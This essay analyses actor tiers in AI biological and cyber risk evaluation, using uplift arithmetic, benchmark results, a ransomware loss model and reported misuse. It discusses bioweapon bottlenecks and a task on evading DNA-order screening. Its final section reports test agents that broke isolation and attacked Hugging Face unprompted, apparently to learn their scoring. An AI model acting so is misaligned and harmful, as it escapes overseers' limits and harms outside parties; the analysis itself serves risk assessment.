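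The lower-tier decisions are easier to understand as precautions, since the laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. That trial used older models, could not exclude a small effect, and found signs of partial progress. Waiting for a significant result would mean releasing several generations of models before the evidence was available. Models with safeguards may also refuse biologists' legitimate questions, which is a reason to keep running trials even after a developer has decided to add safeguards.

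### Whether states have anything to gain

A common argument is that states gain little from AI because they already have specialists. This is convincing for the largest programmes. The Soviet Union, for example, spent tens of billions of dollars on biological weapons. A model that can explain a technique is of little use to an institute where people have practised it for 20 years.

The argument is weaker for smaller programmes. A programme as small as South Africa's may have good people in some fields and nobody in others, and a gap in one field can delay the rest. Suppose a weapon requires success in six fields, and a programme has a 95% chance of success in each field where it has a specialist and a 50% chance where it doesn't. Suppose also that a model raises the 50% to 80%.

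| Programme | Chance of success without the model | Chance of success with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in all six fields | 74% | 74% |
| Specialists in four fields | 20% | 52% |
| Specialists in two fields | 6% | 37% |

The numbers are invented, and it is uncertain whether a model can do the work of a missing specialist. But if it can, "states" is too broad a category for a single conclusion. In the table, the well-staffed programme gains nothing, while the other two gain over 30 percentage points each. The table also assumes that a model is useless to specialists, but Anthropic's expert trials suggest otherwise. Even the well-staffed programme might work faster, or make something more harmful than it had planned.

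A government with money could instead hire the people it lacks, but recruiting for a secret weapons programme is difficult. Candidates may refuse, leave or talk, and a foreign intelligence service may notice whom the government is recruiting. A government can avoid that attention by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own computers. Secrecy also tends to limit what a programme's scientists can discuss with each other, so a model could help even with questions that a colleague could answer.

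Few governments want biological weapons, and a model doesn't change their reasons for avoiding them, such as the fear of retaliation or of infecting their own population. Inexperienced programmes often fail because of poor management, as Aum Shinrikyo's did despite plenty of money, and better technical advice may not fix that. A state that lacks the relevant expertise may also lack the discipline to follow good advice.

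The claim that states gain little seems right for a few experienced programmes and unproven for the rest. The smaller programmes deserve more attention than they get, because they have real laboratories and legal cover but also gaps that a model might fill. Anthropic's original wording, "moderately-resourced state programs", described them fairly well.

The public evidence is very thin. The largest trials used volunteers with little or no training in the relevant work, and the expert trials mostly tested people one at a time for a short period. RAND's 15 teams come closest to a test of an organized group, but they only wrote plans. There is no published measurement of uplift for states, only argument, some history and developers' judgement. Governments may have run classified tests with their own weapons specialists. If so, the results would be more relevant to the upper thresholds than anything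 a developer can learn from volunteers, and a government could share its conclusion with developers without publishing how it reached it.

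## Whether AI can fill the specialist role missing from a small group

A small group, like a small state programme, may fail because it lacks one of the skills the work requires. If a model could supply that skill, the group would perform like a more capable one, and an evaluator would have to move it up a tier. Anthropic's upper threshold depends on this idea, since it concerns a model that can substitute for a rare specialist on a well-funded team with good scientists.

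Sandbrink suggested in 2023 that chatbots could help smaller biological weapons efforts past key bottlenecks. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, though he noted that the cult also failed for other reasons. In 2024, Rose and colleagues made a more specific prediction in a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on AI risks, they expected more powerful language models to help every class of actor, with "considerable uplift" for highly skilled individuals and for somewhat and moderately capable groups. These actors are in the middle of the range and have much, but not all, of what they need. This prediction was a hypothesis, and Rose and colleagues had no measurements of such groups to base it on.

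### The arithmetic of a missing skill

Suppose a project has five roles, all five must succeed, and their chances are independent. Four people are good at their jobs and succeed 90% of the time. Nobody has the training for the fifth job, so whoever attempts it succeeds only 10% of the time. The group's chance of success is

0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 6.6%

If a model raises the chance in the fifth role to 50%, the group's chance becomes

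0.9⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 33%

A small group without a specialist is five times as likely to succeed with the model as without it, even though the model is still much worse than a real specialist. The gain is much smaller if the group has other problems.

| Group | Without the model | With the model | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak role | 6.6% | 33% | 26 |
| Two weak roles, and the model helps with one | 0.7% | 3.6% | 2.9 |
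| Two weak roles, and the model helps with both | 0.7% | 18% | 17.5 |
| One weak role, but four in five such groups fail for a reason the model doesn't affect | 1.3% | 6.6% | 5.2 |

The second group also becomes five times as likely to succeed, but its initial chance was so low that it still almost always fails. In the last row, the shared cause of failure might be a leader who can't keep the members working together. A shared cause reduces the gain only if the model doesn't remove it. If some groups do everything better than others, success in one role will tend to go with success in the others, and the chance that all five roles succeed will be higher than the product of their separate chances.

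Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attempt at epidemic terrorism, and that removing one would not make success certain. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier matters less if the others are strong, and removing several multiplies the risk.

Small groups often form among friends, relatives or fellow believers, who tend to have similar backgrounds, so groups missing several specialists are probably more common than groups missing exactly one. The first row of the table is therefore a poor guide to the typical group. But a general-purpose model covers many fields, while a human recruit usually covers one, so the third row may be more realistic than the second.

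All these probabilities are invented. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) complained that nobody had a detailed model or empirical analysis of how access to information raises risk across the whole chain from planning to harm. The arithmetic shows how that could happen but can't establish the size of the effect. (The paper also concluded that the models available then added no meaningful risk beyond internet access, a judgement that says little about current ones.)

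### Skill that is hard to write down

A specialist knows things that are missing from textbooks. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides this tacit knowledge into three types. *Relational* tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because an expert is keeping a secret or doesn't realize that a beginner needs to know it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what the body has to learn through practice, such as how to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by spending time among its members. Cycling in city traffic requires some collective knowledge too, because a cyclist has to know what other road users will expect.

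A model should be most useful for relational tacit knowledge, because it can fill in steps that one document omits and another contains. It can describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it. It is less clear how a model could help with collective knowledge, such as a laboratory's shared sense of which odd results deserve attention. Righetti similarly divides the help an AI "lab coach" might give into adding detail to written instructions, troubleshooting failed work and teaching fine motor skills.

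In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that weapons programmes fail because of poor teamwork and management as much as because of scientific problems. In her account, teams that have learned to work together hold much of the important knowledge. They easily lose it when people leave or when secrecy keeps colleagues apart, so a programme may gain little from a set of documents or one hired scientist. If she is right, many groups belong in the last row of the table, and most of them would fail even with a perfect specialist.

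The opposing view is that much of this skill only seems tacit. Experts can write down more than they usually do, a video can show a technique that is hard to describe, and a kit or a robot can make some manual skills unnecessary. Collins's scheme partly supports this view, since he accepts that relational knowledge can be made explicit and that machines can perform many somatic skills. Righetti rates expert agreement on the difficulty of the laboratory work as medium and the evidence as limited.

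The argument for automation seems strong for routine techniques but weak for collective knowledge. It also does not address Ouagrham-Gormley's point about management, because a group can have excellent instructions and still be unable to organize the work.

### Knowing the answer and diagnosing a failure

Models have done best on written questions about what a specialist knows. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety and released in 2025, tests practical troubleshooting of laboratory experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties averaged about 22%, and the leading model of early 2025 scored nearly twice that.

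Since then, scores at the experts' level have become common. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for programming was roughly on par with the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results for the 107 image-free questions in the July 2026 version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on these, while the best of 13 open-weight models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. On a related SecureBio test about work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%.

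The strict scoring may make the gap between models and experts look larger than it is in practice. Suppose every question has six statements and the judgements are independent. An expert who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time would get 22% of the questions right, while a model that does so 91% of the time would get 57%. The model would make fewer than half as many mistakes on individual statements, which is a real advantage, but both would be useful advisers who are sometimes wrong.

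The test also gives the model a complete description of the problem. In the lab, someone has to notice the problem, decide which details matter and describe them accurately. The latest results leave out the 172 questions with images, although a photograph may be the best description a beginner can offer. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the best models came within five percentage points of the company's estimate of expert performance. A written test can cover only the tacit knowledge that someone has put into words, so it is mainly evidence about what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

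Some evidence suggests that models help people find mistakes as well as answer questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated that novices' written responses were 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error when the novices had AI, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. The errors were on paper, so the result doesn't show that a model would find the fault in a failed experiment.

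### Doing the work

ABC-Bench gives a model tools and asks it to complete tasks rather than answer questions. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join, getting past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and writing code for a liquid-handling robot. They compared the models with experts who had at least two years of programming experience and a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience. The experts had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI.

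| Task | Average expert score | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70–100% |
| Getting past safety checks | 22% | 39–78%, for the four models that mostly answered |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51–100% |

Three models refused the second task every time, and a fourth refused it in more than 90% of attempts. The open-weight models rarely refused. Liu and colleagues think the models did worse on this task because it has no published method to follow, while the other two tasks use well-documented techniques. A model could therefore help a small group more if the missing specialist's work is routine than if it requires inventiveness.

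The expert scores probably understate what a good specialist can do. All three tasks reward programming, and several experts lost marks through coding mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an expert designing DNA would more naturally use purpose-built software or work by hand. The comparison is still relevant to a group with no such expert. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who could program averaged 78% on the same design task with AI and 17% without it.

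Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high webcam photographs of the robot and the instructions for a commercial kit, and a human assistant told the model where the liquids were. The assistant returned any error messages to the model, which usually corrected its code on the first attempt. All three runs joined the DNA correctly.

The experiment covered only one routine step, using a kit that included its own test material. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The robot replaced some of the manual skill, while the human assistant and the laboratory supplied the rest. A group without a robot would still need someone trained in laboratory work. In the eight-week laboratory trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it.

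### Judging whether the work is good

A specialist can also tell a sound result from a plausible bad one, an ability that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically give its user. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When novices with AI reported being completely confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without AI. A group that acted on such answers would still often be wrong.

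The problem is worse when a model is inconsistent. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam averaged 28% on the ABC-Bench task about safety checks, but 52% when only the best of three attempts was counted. A specialist might recognize the best attempt, but a group without one would have to guess. Beam and Kimi K3 both outscore experts on the virology test, yet 17 of the 20 novices in the same report's small trial scored zero.

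A group that lacks a specialist may still have other competent members. A biologist from a neighbouring field could reject some of a model's bad suggestions even if they couldn't come up with the good ones, so results from complete novices may understate how much such a group would gain. There seems to be no published trial of mixed teams that could settle this.

A suitable trial would give teams a harmless project and compare a full team, a team without one specialist, and a team with a model in that specialist's place. The trial could measure how much of the lost performance the model restores. In the five-role example, the chance of success is 59% with a real specialist, 6.6% with nobody suitable and 33% with the model, so the model restores half of the loss. Evaluators could then repeat the trial with a different specialist removed, since a model may replace a data analyst much better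 than a laboratory technician.

### Recruiting and leading

Senior specialists often choose colleagues, divide the work, train beginners and decide when to abandon an approach. A model can draft a schedule or suggest who should do what, but none of the tests above measures whether a group would organize itself better as a result. If Ouagrham-Gormley's account is right, this may be the most important thing to measure.

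Zhang grades domain knowledge and organizational capacity separately. A model that supplied the missing knowledge would raise a group's grade for knowledge but not for organizational capacity. If members hide their failures from the leader, they would still do so, and the model would be working from their false reports. A human specialist might also bring a laboratory job, a supplier's trust and help with manual work, none of which a model would bring.

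### A group that needs no recruit

A model does have one advantage over a human specialist. Every outsider a group approaches may refuse and call the police, or may already be an informant. Suppose each approach carries a 20% chance of exposing the group, and it takes three approaches to find a willing specialist. The group then has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting through recruitment undetected. With the specialist on board, all five roles have a 90% chance of success, but the overall chance is

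0.8³ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%

The group that uses the model instead has a 33% chance of success. In this example, the model is much worse at the job than the specialist, but the group still does slightly better with the model because it doesn't have to ask a specialist for help.

The advantage is smaller with a hosted model than with an open-weight one, because the hosting company may notice what the group is asking. Righetti observes that authorities already seem to detect illegal laboratories only sporadically, and that very small operations may be even harder to notice. If groups stop looking for specialists, police will hear about fewer plots from people the groups tried to recruit, and will depend more on members who change their minds and suppliers who report suspicious customers.

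## Actor tiers in cyber risk

Cybercriminals who lack a specialist can often hire one. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment. Many lease their software to smaller groups, called *affiliates*, for a share of the ransom. Other criminals sell stolen logins. This trade leaves records, so evaluators can profile cybercriminals using data that have no equivalent for biological threats.

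Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, collect many of these figures for SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk. In early 2025, ransomware gangs claimed 600 to 800 victims a month. Their daily total exceeded the number of people in the University of Maryland's database who pursued biological agents over three decades, which was 13. Analysts counted 68 active ransomware groups in 2023 and 95 in 2024. LockBit, once the most active group, had about 190 affiliates before police disrupted it in February 2024. Analysts also know many prices, from the monthly rent for criminal software to the 20% or so of each ransom that affiliates pass on to the gang.

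Successful attacks are much better recorded than failed ones. One source counted 493 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2022. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 3,000 people work as affiliates, so each would have made about 160,000 attempts that year. The source probably counts every email or automated scan as an attempt. Evaluators still have to estimate how often a group seriously tries to attack someone.

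### Thresholds with and without an actor

Despite this data, OpenAI says less about the actor in its cyber thresholds than in its biological ones. Magic is more specific, describing an undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. This actor has the budget of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale, but not its ten professionals. Few criminals today fit that description, but it is still sensible for an AI company to worry about such an actor, because computing may be able to replace the other nine people.

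OpenAI's High threshold covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold. The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets "given only a high level desired goal".

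These definitions specify the target's defences but not the user, so OpenAI can test for them without deciding who counts as a novice. The Critical definition does imply an actor, though, because someone who only has to state a goal needs no skill, colleagues or attack tools. On Zhang's grid, this person could be in the lowest tier for almost everything and would need only access to the model and enough money to run it. The High definition is harder to translate into an actor profile because it depends on what counts as a bottleneck. A shortage of skilled labour is a bottleneck for a lone criminal but perhaps not for a large state, so two evaluators could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it has removed a bottleneck.

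In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level, and in September it placed Astra at that level. OpenAI could make both decisions without estimating how many more people could now carry out a serious attack, or how much damage they would do.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues try to estimate this damage as an expected annual loss in dollars. They multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They cover nine scenarios, with actors based on RAND's levels.

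| RAND level | Actor assumed | What the actor does |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One amateur with up to $1,000 and several days | Diverts invoice payments from smaller firms |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 | Steals data and demands money, or steals logins and sells them (two scenarios) |
| OC3 | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Holds a small company to ransom, does the same to a large one, or shuts down online services (three scenarios) |
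| OC4 | A leading state cyber unit | Cuts off power from a regional electricity company or a much larger one (two scenarios) |
| OC5 | A top state's cyber unit on a priority operation | Steals designs for missiles and aircraft |

Murray and colleagues left out combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. This makes sense for describing today's crime, but an amateur becoming able to attack a power grid is one of the changes evaluators most want to know about. They acknowledge that if there are currently no such attackers, there is no baseline to multiply, so someone has to invent the number that AI would add.

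### One ransomware scenario with its numbers

In the scenario that Murray and colleagues document most fully, an OC3 group attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The researchers start with an estimated 700 affiliates worldwide and narrow that number down.

| Which affiliates | Number left |
|---|---|
| All | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people (roughly a third) | 200 |
| Those that attack companies of this size (40%) | 80 |
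| Those that both steal data and lock files (40%) | 32 |
| Those that break in the way the scenario assumes (29%) | About 10 |

Their interval runs from 1 to 40 groups. The figure of 700 is probably the weakest. It comes from assuming 150 affiliates for each of three large gangs and 50 for each of five others, but Murray and colleagues think about 80 gangs were active. If the remaining 72 had only ten affiliates each, the total would roughly double, unless the gangs share affiliates.

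They estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways. Ten people could manage about 150 a year. Working back from the number of successful attacks per criminal gives about 350, and a group that needs one ransom a month to stay together would have to make about 400. They settled on 200, with an interval from 75 to 500. However, the estimates of 350 and 400 assume a success rate of about 10%, while the scenario's rate is 6.4%. At 6.4%, those estimates would be about 550 and 625, both above the top of the interval.

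The 6.4% comes from nine steps, all of which must succeed:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. The total is roughly $0.8 million, and the expected loss each year is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

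Murray and colleagues check the scenario against criminals' incomes. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which they find plausible. However, the scenario also implies about 13 successful attacks per group each year, while their figures for two large gangs suggest only three to six per affiliate. Some affiliates are only one or two people, so a group of ten should carry out more attacks than the average affiliate, but nobody knows how many more.

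### How benchmark scores change the estimate

To include AI, Murray and colleagues linked each number they expected AI to affect with one of two benchmarks, either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked nine cybersecurity experts, for example, how many groups would attempt the attack if a model could solve a particular task and all easier ones. The experts answered for tasks of increasing difficulty, discussed their answers and then revised them.

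This took too long to repeat for every scenario, so in the other eight the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five invented specialists. They tried both methods on the ransomware scenario. Claude's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates therefore implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI than Claude's did, in some cases over ten times as large.

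With Claude's answers, the most likely annual loss in the ransomware scenario is $103 million if attackers have the best AI of October 2025 and $196 million if they have AI that can do every task in both benchmarks. These figures come from simulations, so they aren't comparable with the $102 million above. The most likely number of groups rises from 12 to 18, and the attempts per group from about 215 to 250. The interval for the lower loss runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, so the uncertainty is far larger than the effect of better AI.

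The benchmarks are also a poor guide to some of these numbers. Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for negotiating a ransom, so they used Cybench, partly because it includes tasks on encryption. They concede the fit is not ideal.

Across the nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help weak actors more than strong ones. The OC1 amateur gained the most from the AI of October 2025, but the estimated risk fell with AI in two scenarios, the OC5 espionage and the ransomware attack on a large company. Claude's answers suggested that AI tools would hinder such skilled attackers. Claude also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI, which lowered the averages. Part of the fall therefore comes from the method, so it is weak evidence that states gain nothing from AI.

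### How the UK grades tasks by human skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber tasks by the kind of person who could do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require ten years or more. AISI reports that models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of the report. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time.

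AISI also grades tasks by how long they would take an expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI calculates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to less than an hour by April 2026. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI doesn't know whether this is the start of a faster trend.

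A more realistic test simulates an attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

These results suggest that a model can do a few days of a skilled professional's work, at least on an unmonitored network. This is close to RAND's OC2, one capable professional working for several weeks, so assessors might need to profile an amateur with an unrestricted model as OC2 when the targets are weak. OC3 is much further away, because ten people working full-time for three months put in about 5,000 hours, 250 times as many as AISI's 20-hour simulation. Models may be able to do far more than 20 hours of such work, but AISI's tasks are too short to measure this.

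In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley calculates from AISI's first Mythos results that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. This gives a state good reason to hire the expert, but it matters less to an amateur who knows no experts and might be reported for approaching one.

The actor also needs access to a suitable model. On 70 of its shorter tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the most capable closed models released four months earlier. In 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. A criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may therefore have to wait only a few months for an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

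### What reported misuse adds

Anthropic has published several cases in which criminals or states used its models. In August 2025 it described a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built working software without Claude. If that is right, a person with an amateur's skills was supplying other criminals, though the advertised prices don't show that anyone used the ransomware successfully.

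The same report describes an extortionist who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. That is more than the 13 victims expected from a ten-person group in a year in SaferAI's scenario. The comparison is rough because this criminal only stole data, which is easier than also locking files. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000, though the victims may have paid much less.

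In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The company also found that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check them.

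Some security researchers doubted this account because Anthropic had published none of the technical evidence needed to verify it. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If it is a share of individual actions, the remaining 10–20% could include the most difficult decisions, such as whom to attack and which results to believe. The case is still some evidence that AI has something to offer skilled attackers, since a state-backed group evidently thought Claude was worth using.

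These cases can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service and reports only what it detects. They are more useful for checking whether a profile is realistic. The extortionist, for example, had the reach of a gang without the staff, and none of RAND's current levels fits him.

### Actors who supervise agents

When an AI agent carries out most of an attack, the attacker's own skills are a much weaker predictor of what they can do. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, an average attempt takes about five days of one person's time. If an agent reduced this to half a day of supervision, one person could oversee ten attempts a week, or about 500 a year. SaferAI assumes 200 a year for a group of ten. At the scenario's success rate, someone who might be in the lowest tier for both knowledge and organization would carry out 32 successful attacks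 a year.

An AI agent wouldn't remove every obstacle. The experts in SaferAI's study disagreed about how many new criminals AI would bring in, and some thought the hardest part of becoming an affiliate was getting a gang to accept you. LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims are also more likely to pay a group with a reputation for carrying out its threats. Each extra attack gives the police another chance to notice, so some groups might not want to make 500 attempts even if they could.

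An evaluator could deal with this by writing two profiles for the same actor, one for the person alone and one for the person with the agent. The second profile would need details that Zhang's grid leaves out, such as which model the person can get, whether its safeguards work and how many copies the person can afford to run. The evaluator would also need to update it with each new generation of models, while the profile of the person alone could stay the same for years.

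### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. (OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.)

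This attack had no threat actor in the usual sense, because no person, group or state was using the agents to cause harm. Parts of a threat actor profile still apply. Seven hundred agents would be in Zhang's top tier by headcount, they had a large company's computers, and the attack lasted about three days. But uplift does not apply, because there was no human attacker for the model to help, so an uplift trial could find that a model gives criminals no help and still miss this risk.

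The agents most resembled insiders, because they were already running on OpenAI's systems with access OpenAI had given them. The precautions OpenAI announced for Astra in August are similar to those an employer might use for staff who handle dangerous materials. They include isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitoring during training, testing and ordinary use.

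OpenAI's Critical threshold works better here than one that names a novice or a team, because it depends only on what the model can do without help. But it doesn't cover how likely a model is to attack someone unprompted. To measure that, evaluators could give agents difficult tasks inside a sealed copy of a network and count how often the agents exceed their limits. Evaluators would have one advantage over people who study criminals or terrorists, because a developer can know exactly how many agents it is running.
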